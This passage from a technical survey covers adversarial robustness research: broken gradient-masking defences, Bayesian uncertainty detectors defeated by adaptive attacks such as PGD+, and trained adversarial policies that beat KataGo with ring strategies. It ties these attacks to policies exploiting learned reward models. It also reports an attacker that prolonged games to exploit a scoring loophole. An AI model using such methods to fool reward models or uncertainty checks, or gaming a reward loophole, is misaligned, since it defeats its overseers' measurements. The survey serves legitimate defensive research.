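In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) reported robustness close to the record without adversarial training. Their network sees each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. The idea comes partly from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and so never sees exactly the same image twice.

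The network also classifies the image at many of its intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly represented a dog. They combined the layers' predictions with CrossMax, a rule that limits how much any one layer can contribute.

Suppose three layers give "dog" and "cat" the scores (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 20), where an attacker has pushed the last layer strongly towards "cat". A simple average gives 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "cat". CrossMax works as follows:

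1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0).
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers. In this example it is already zero for both classes.
3. For each class, take the score at a fixed rank, such as the second highest. This gives 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so the answer is "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that a large network pretrained on ImageNet reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%. Altering an image to raise the network's score for a class also produced recognisable features of that class, which they took as further evidence of robustness.

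Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the design was hiding its gradient. They first checked the original attack by replacing the network's last layer so that every test image was certain to have a counterexample within the limit. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages and ran it on 100 test images from each dataset:

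| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, aimed at a copy that uses a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

When each image was attacked with whichever of this attack and a second one worked better, accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6%. None of the techniques was new. The layers had disagreed when the attack targeted only the final output, but an attack on their average could mislead enough of them at once to change the prediction.

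Zhang and colleagues had also made a mistake in an earlier version, which reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

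They tested the released code, which starts at 62% on CIFAR-10, because the larger models behind the 72% were not public. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a version that uses all 54 layers. This is already less than half of the original 48%, and a better attack might lower it further. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network for two altered images, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. The test used only those two images and a short list of possible answers, but it fits the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues that changes of 8/255 sometimes alter the right label.

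### Which architectures gain more from adversarial training

Since hidden gradients weaken adversarial training, networks with smoother gradients might benefit more from it. The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. The slope of smooth alternatives such as GELU changes gradually. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) cites work that found smooth activation functions to improve the robustness of adversarially trained networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

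Singh and colleagues compared three designs of similar size that already use GELU. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate patches of the image to one another. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring values and shrinks the image in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S keeps the transformer's layout but uses convolutions instead of attention. Each design normally starts by cutting the image into separate patches, but the researchers also tried starting with a convolutional stem, a few small convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually.

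All the networks in the table were trained only against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, so their training did not include the Euclidean attack.

| Network | First layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, Euclidean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patches | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
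| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional stem | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | Patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The stem added 0.9 to 4.1 points against the attack used in training, but 10 to 13 points against the Euclidean attack. It also reduced the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 4.6 points to 1.4. Much of the apparent difference between convolution and attention therefore came from the first few layers. In the isotropic layout, attention and convolution were almost equal with patches, but attention was 2.2 points ahead with a stem.

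Against the 4/255 attack, better training had a larger effect than any of these changes. ConvNeXt-T without the stem scored 37.1%, and gained 11.5 points when Singh and colleagues started from an ordinarily trained network, varied the training images more heavily and trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 50.

Published comparisons often vary architecture and training together. The 2026 study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but the oldest design, ResNet-101, had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three. Differences in the networks' robustness may therefore come from training rather than architecture.

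*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers more designs. It adversarially trains 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million weights, on six small datasets, tuning the training settings for each network. The tests include clean images, three kinds of attack, and common faults such as blur. A large ConvNeXt did best overall, averaging 66% accuracy across all the tests and datasets. A ConvNeXt with about a third as many weights, the same pretraining and the same training loss averaged 50%. This 16-point gap is much larger than the 3 points that Gowal and colleagues gained on CIFAR-10 by making their network deeper and wider, perhaps because larger networks learn more during pretraining that is useful on a small dataset.

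Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets, though networks that mix convolution with attention did best among the smallest networks. The TRADES loss helped convolutional and mixed networks more than plain adversarial training did, but made little difference to attention-based networks. The study leaves open whether attention would do better in networks with more than 90 million weights.

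Other evidence also suggests that the ranking depends on training and data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which transformers were no more robust than convolutional networks under the same training, and one in which an extra training penalty put transformers ahead. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that transformers hardly worked on CIFAR-10, but Wu and colleagues have since reached 75.0% on it by training a transformer on huge numbers of synthetic images.

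It is unclear whether any of these rankings carry over to reward models. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* excludes language models on the grounds that they need a separate study, and a convolutional stem for images has no obvious equivalent for text.

### Changes to networks after training

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modify a network that has already had adversarial training. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training set, then replace values close to the mean with the mean itself. If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little useful information but an attacker can exploit them.

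Under AutoAttack, this replacement raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points on ImageNet. But it creates a flat region where the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues added it after training partly because it would have blocked the training signal, and it blocks an attacker's gradient in the same way. The adaptive attacks recorded by RobustBench erased the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, leaving accuracy slightly below the original networks' AutoAttack results. Blocked gradients could therefore explain the whole improvement on these two datasets, and the ImageNet result should be tested with adaptive attacks too.

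*MixedNUTS* (2024) instead combines a robust network with a more accurate, ordinary one. It transforms the robust network's scores to exploit that network's tendency to be more confident when it is right, then mixes the two networks' probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the combination has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.7% and 73.7% for the leading single network. On ImageNet, it has 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, while Bunzel gives an average clean accuracy of 77.9% for the ten most robust ImageNet networks. The method recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, but it depends on the adversarially trained network for robustness, and running both networks takes more computation.

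## Weight uncertainty, from early claims to re-tests

Many settings of a network's weights fit its training data about equally well. Researchers who use weight uncertainty as a defence hope that networks with different settings will give different outputs for the same counterexample. Several studies from 2017 onwards reported that this worked for image classifiers. When other researchers repeated the tests with better attacks, nearly all the reported robustness disappeared.

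### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop, the method that Amodei and colleagues cite for weight uncertainty, comes from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015). It starts from a prior P(w), the probability of each setting w of the weights before training. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

P(w|D) ∝ P(D|w) · P(w).

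P(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct training labels. Ideally, a prediction would average over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability, but nobody can compute this average for a network of useful size. Bayes by Backprop therefore fits a simpler distribution, q, in which each weight has its own normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To keep σ positive, the method defines σ as log(1 + e^ρ) and adjusts ρ.

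One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε for each weight from the standard normal distribution.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε. If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.1 and ε is −1.2, the weight is 0.38.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of examples and compute the cost, log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(D|w).
4. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to every μ and ρ, and move each of them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

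Since all the randomness is in ε, each weight is a smooth function of μ and ρ, and the usual method of computing gradients still works. Averaged over many draws, the cost is

KL[q(w) ‖ P(w)] − E[log P(D|w)].

The first term is the KL divergence between q and the prior, and the second measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data. Suppose the prior for a weight is a standard normal curve. A weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.44 to the first term. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises this to 1.93, so narrowing the curve is worthwhile only if it increases the log-probability of the training labels by more than 1.49. A weight that matters little to the fit keeps a wide curve. Adding data makes the second term larger but not the first, so the curves narrow.

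Blundell and colleagues' prior mixes a narrow and a wide bell curve, both centred on zero, so most weights can stay near zero while a few are large. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, gives default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5 for the two curves. On handwritten digits, the largest network had an error rate of 1.32% with this prior, compared with 2.04% with a single bell curve as the prior and 1.88% after ordinary training.

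The method doubles the number of values to learn. Blundell and colleagues also note that variational methods like theirs tend to underestimate uncertainty. But when they fitted a curve to scattered points, the predictions spread out in regions without data, where an ordinary network gave a single curve with high confidence. A defence against counterexamples would need this behaviour, though they did not test any counterexamples.

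### Dropout, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the network several times on the same input and measures how much the outputs vary.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs much more computation. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape in which more probable settings lie lower, and gives the ball occasional random pushes. In the long run, the ball visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers therefore judge faster methods against it, but in practice it only works for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

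A deep ensemble is several ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. It has no explicit prior or posterior, but a designer can use disagreement between its members in the same way.

### Data noise and epistemic uncertainty

A network can be unsure because the picture is ambiguous or because it has not learned enough. With several sampled networks, a designer can separate the two by using entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and it splits exactly into two parts:

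H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + epistemic uncertainty.

The table shows three cases with two networks, each deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.

| Probability of "cat", network A | Probability of "cat", network B | Total uncertainty | Data noise | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

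In the first row, each network is confident but they disagree, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. In the second, both treat the picture as ambiguous. An attacker who wants a dog classified as a cat without being detected needs the outcome in the third row, where both networks confidently make the same mistake.

### Why researchers expected robustness

The simplest argument is that counterexamples are unlike the training data, so they should produce high epistemic uncertainty. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) found that the uncertainty of dropout networks rose as an attack moved digit images away from the data, and suggested using this uncertainty to identify counterexamples. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) reported further evidence from pictures of cats and dogs.

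A second argument is that averaging over many networks might remove the gradient that an attacker follows. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, presented a theorem that the average gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero at ordinary inputs, under these conditions:

- The network is so wide, and has trained on so much data, that every sampled set of weights gives the right output for every ordinary input.
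- Ordinary inputs form a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs.
- The sampled weights come from the exact posterior.
- The prior does not favour any of the networks that fit the data equally well.

Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is zero in all ordinary data and the right output is x₁. Every function of the form x₁ + c·x₂ then fits the data perfectly. If c is 5, an attacker who raises x₂ by 0.1 moves the output by 0.5. But a network with c = −5 fits equally well, so the posterior gives it the same weight, and the two slopes cancel when the networks are averaged. Carbone and colleagues argue that every network has such an opposite. By the same reasoning, they expect no protection from training networks on different random resamples of the data, because those networks would differ mainly along the surface on which the data lie, not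 in directions off it.

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, described the cancellation in the earlier study as a conjecture and proved it for infinitely wide networks when the surface is flat. In a toy problem whose data lay on a line, a Bayesian network with 512 hidden units had an average slope of 0.013 in the direction off the line, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size.

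Even under ideal conditions, this result is weaker than robustness. In the example with x₂, averaging removes the weakness because the average output no longer depends on x₂. In general, though, the theorem covers only the gradient at the original input, and the loss may start to rise a short distance away. A gradient of zero would then hide a counterexample from some attacks without removing it, as with the vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described two years earlier.

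Carbone and colleagues also tested a Bayesian network, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on 500 images of digits, with changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 97.0% under PGD but only 85.0% under random changes of the same size. They took this as evidence that vanishing gradients had made the attack ineffective. Athalye and colleagues also list random changes doing more damage than an attack as one of the warning signs that the attack is failing to find counterexamples that exist.

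### The attack on dropout detection

By then, attackers had already defeated one detector based on uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including one by Feinman and colleagues that used Monte Carlo dropout. This detector ran the network about 30 times on each image, added up the variances of the outputs and rejected the image if the total was above a threshold. Against two weak attacks on digits, it caught 96% of counterexamples while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean images. It also caught 95% of counterexamples from a strong attack on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored the detector.

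Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack added the detector's output to the attacker's goal, but the detector still caught 60% of the counterexamples. They then took several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for one change that made all the copies give the same wrong answer. An image that fools enough random copies will probably fool any new copy, so the variance stays low. This second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

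Dropout made the attack harder. The average change needed to fool the detector, measured by Euclidean distance, rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold but remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", and considered randomization the most promising direction for further work.

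They attributed the extra difficulty to transfer, since fooling random copies of a network is nearly the same task as fooling an unseen network. The digit counterexamples also fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Disagreement between networks can therefore reveal only counterexamples that do not transfer, which is a problem if most counterexamples exploit features the networks share.

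### The re-test of Bayesian networks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the claims about Bayesian networks that came with public code and that nobody had yet refuted. They found errors in every case. When they corrected the attack on Carbone and colleagues' digit classifier, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 97.0% to 2.19%.

One error affected all the code they examined. An attack program normally takes raw scores from a classifier and converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax. A Bayesian neural network averages the probabilities from many sampled networks, so its output has already been through softmax. The programs applied softmax again, which shrinks the differences between classes. With ten classes, a probability of 100% for the correct class becomes 23%. If the network instead gives 100% to a wrong class, the correct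 class's probability rises from 0% to 9%. This weakens the signal that the attack follows.

Another error in the attack on Carbone and colleagues' network was that it averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. The network's output is the average of their predictions, so the attack should increase the loss of that average. Suppose ten sampled networks each give the correct class a probability of 90%. Lowering one of those probabilities to one in a billion raises the average loss by about 2, but the average prediction falls only from 90% to 81%, and the answer stays the same. An attack on the average loss may therefore favour changes that do little to alter the answer.

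The networks' scores were also so large that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. Croce and Hein had found the same fault in other defences. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while searching for counterexamples, then tested the results on the unmodified network.

The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% probably overstates the effect of the coding errors, because Feng and colleagues report a limit of 0.3 for their attack on these networks, three times the original limit. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, are more comparable because both teams used a limit of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy under PGD for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while Feng and colleagues' own network, trained with the same method, had 6.7%. Feng and colleagues also found no significant advantage over ordinary networks at smaller limits.

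Smith and Gal's detection experiment had other faults. They ran the clean, noisy and attacked pictures through the network in separate groups, but left on a setting that adjusts the network to each group, so the groups could have become distinguishable for reasons unrelated to the attack. They also mistakenly cut the pixel values of the noisy pictures from a range of 0–255 to 0–1, which erased most of the pictures' content and made the network wrongly confident about them. After Feng and colleagues fixed these problems, uncertainty identified counterexamples no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty was no more useful than total uncertainty.

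They then trained their own networks with several methods, including the newer function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD.

| Method | Digits, limit 0.3 | Clothing, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | Not tested |
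| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary training | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

None of the Bayesian methods is meaningfully better than ordinary training. But the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks had only about 100,000 weights, so larger ones might do better.

Feng and colleagues dispute that the vanishing-gradient theorem explains anything about real networks, but not that it holds in the infinite limit. A version of Bortolussi and colleagues' study that cites work from 2023 still reports considerable robustness. When changes to digit images were limited to 0.1, its Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network. But this attack also averaged the gradients of separate losses, so 86.4% is probably too high. Bortolussi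 and colleagues found a similar advantage under an attack that estimates the slope from small changes to the input instead of using gradients. That is better evidence, though such an attack would also fail if the network's outputs were so extreme that small input changes had no measurable effect on them.

### Lowering accuracy, then uncertainty

To attack detectors, Feng and colleagues used a two-stage version of PGD that they call PGD+. The first 40 steps change the image to make the average prediction wrong. The next 40 start from the resulting image and reduce the total uncertainty, staying within the allowed distance of the original. Each step uses ten sampled networks. This worked better than using all 80 steps to reduce accuracy or combining both goals in every step.

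They measured detection on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. They discarded the most uncertain images first, recorded the accuracy on the rest, and averaged this over discard rates from 0% to 99%. If every attack succeeds and the network classifies every clean image correctly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random discarding scores 50%, and a detector that discards all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

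On CIFAR-10, all three Bayesian methods scored about 20% against PGD+, so they mostly discarded the clean images and kept the counterexamples. They scored nearly as badly against ordinary PGD, which does not target uncertainty. Pushing an image towards a wrong answer had apparently made the sampled networks agree on that answer. Against the one-step attack, they scored between 77% and 85%, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested that detection worked. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% against PGD+ on digits, better than the other methods, but only 41% on clothing.

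Feng and colleagues also attacked a more common use of Bayesian uncertainty, detecting unfamiliar kinds of input. They altered pictures of clothing to reduce the uncertainty of networks trained on digits. The score for telling clothing from digits fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20% for the three approximate methods, and to 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

This failure is particularly relevant to learned rewards. If a developer subtracts a reward model's uncertainty from its score, the policy gets the highest reward for answers with a high score and low uncertainty, much like the images that PGD+ searches for.

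### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Rejecting a suspicious input seems easier than classifying it correctly, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector is robust to changes of size ε around an input x. This means that it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the right answer or rejects it. Anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that is robust to changes of half the size:

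1. Run the detector on the altered input x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts x itself, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any other input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be right. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

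The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network, so the construction is not a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than computation does, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim to detect counterexamples at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify them at 4/255.

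For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance, counting rejected counterexamples as successes. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

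Results backed by proofs fit the theory much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs thus lets a model withstand perturbations roughly twice as large at similar accuracy.

Limits on classifiers also apply to detectors in the same way. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy against shifts of 0.4. The same ceiling applies to a detector that correctly classifies 99% of clean inputs, but for shifts of 0.8. The reduction requires a limit on how far the attacker can move from the original input, so it does not cover a policy that can write any answer.

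### Combining weight uncertainty with adversarial training

Several teams have combined Bayesian networks with adversarial training. Feng and colleagues review the results, which are not encouraging. Adv-BNN, from 2018, trains a distribution over weights on counterexamples. Roland Zimmermann showed in 2019 that its robustness fell significantly when the attack averaged gradients over sampled networks, and adversarial training alone may explain the remaining robustness. Uchendu and colleagues found only small improvements from a similar combination in 2021.

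Doan and colleagues observed in 2022 that direct adversarial training can make the posterior collapse, so that the sampled networks are nearly alike. They proposed a different training objective to prevent this.

Feng and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds, because replacing the training data with counterexamples changes the D in Bayes' theorem, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. This may not matter to a developer who only wants robust answers, but it matters more to one who relies on the uncertainty, which none of these studies tested under attack.

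The same coding errors affected adversarial tests in the work on certified training by Wicker, Chen and colleagues. According to Feng and colleagues, the errors raised one network's apparent robust accuracy on clothing images to 40%, when the correct figure would be about 6%. The errors do not affect the proofs, because certificates do not depend on how well an attack works.

Feng and colleagues did not re-test the detector in *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021), because it adds random noise to the weights of an ordinary network instead of estimating a posterior. The detector compares the distributions of values inside the network for natural and attacked images, and Li, Tang and colleagues report success even against an attack customised for it. Given how other detectors have fared, it should be tested with an independent adaptive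 attack before anyone relies on it.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) extended the attacks on uncertainty. It used small changes to make variational Bayesian networks uncertain about ordinary digits, and stronger ones to make them more confident about pictures of letters from the notMNIST dataset. Lowering uncertainty about the letters was harder than raising it for the digits. This is mildly encouraging for designers who want strange inputs to trigger a warning, but the networks still became steadily more confident about the letters as the allowed change grew.

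*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) returns to adversarial training, using Bayesian networks trained on attacked images alone or on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In some versions, a second network generates the attacks. The tests include PGD+ and an attack that maximises uncertainty, and they measure the quality of the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy. So far, they cover only handwritten digits and two small datasets with numerical outputs, so it is unclear whether adversarial training could make a larger network's uncertainty estimates trustworthy.

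## Adversarial training when the attacker may do anything legal

Most tests on images limit how much the attacker may change a given picture. A policy trained against a reward model has no such limit, and neither does an opponent in a board game, who may play any legal sequence of moves. The most thorough experiments without such a limit use Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any person.

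Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because robustness looked easy to achieve there. An attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn. Nothing in the game forces a player to give up ordinary strength for robustness, unlike in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Go AIs also had a known weakness to repair.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

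In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

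Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at this budget. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. A human amateur would easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before it loses the ring, often with one move to go.

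The attacker generally plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from records of its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched with 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. People have since used the same strategy against both. Comparing several programs may therefore fail to detect the attack, because they often make the same mistake.

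### How the attacker trains

KataGo learns by playing against itself, whereas the attacker learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It can run KataGo's network on any position, but it cannot see the weights or compute gradients. Training repeats these steps:

1. The attacker plays games against the frozen defender. It chooses its moves with its own tree search, usually of 600 visits, and uses the defender's network to predict the defender's replies.
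2. The training program keeps only the positions in which it was the attacker's turn, so that the attacker does not learn to imitate the defender.
3. The program adjusts the attacker's network to predict the moves that its search chose and the results of the games.
4. When the attacker wins often enough, typically 75% of games, it moves on to a stronger defender, which is either a later version of KataGo or the same version with more search.

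Wang and colleagues trained their attacker from random weights, using the equivalent of 2,223 days of computation on one Nvidia V100 GPU. They estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10%.

Training a policy against a fixed reward model is similar to training the Go attacker, except that the policy receives only scores, while the attacker can query the defender's network about every move it considers.

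Before finding the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After KataGo was patched with a hard-coded rule about passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. Repeating the same training against the patched program produced the ring attack.

The attackers' own reward had a loophole too. Tseng and colleagues noticed that one attacker prolonged games until they reached the move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board, which could turn a losing position into a win. When they counted such games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero. The loophole was in a scoring rule, so making a neural network more robust would not have closed it.

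### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its practice games to start from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more versions of the attack. After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then trained existing attackers further against this December 2023 version. One of them won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a new variant of the ring. Another started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the ring trick, and found a different weakness. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by this rule as input, so it had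 the information to avoid the mistake. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective above 1,024.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues responded with another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its additional training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then.

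### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, which preserved its ordinary strength. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender.

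At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and also did well against attackers from earlier rounds. But the defenders rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were weak players. After the ninth defender finished training, a final attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and especially the shape of the group inside, but a person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. The defenders seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring but not the general principle that a ring can be captured.

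A defender might do well against attackers that developed alongside it and still fail against others. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a fresh attacker against the ninth defender, starting from the same early attacker as in the gift attack and without access to the intermediate defenders. It also ended up using a ring, though an unusual one, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the defender's total, which includes the compute for the attackers used to train it. A second fresh attacker, based on the original ring attacker, won 91% at the same budget.

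At 4,096 visits, the two fresh attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, and further training had stopped helping. The defender may still be vulnerable when it searches more. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so a plateau may be temporary. The final attacker from the nine rounds had never trained against more than 512 visits, but it won 42% of games at 65,536.

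### A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network

Wu suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits and surpassed them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

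The original ring attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board, where the transformer should have had less trouble processing the whole board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%.

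Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits its undiscovered weaknesses.

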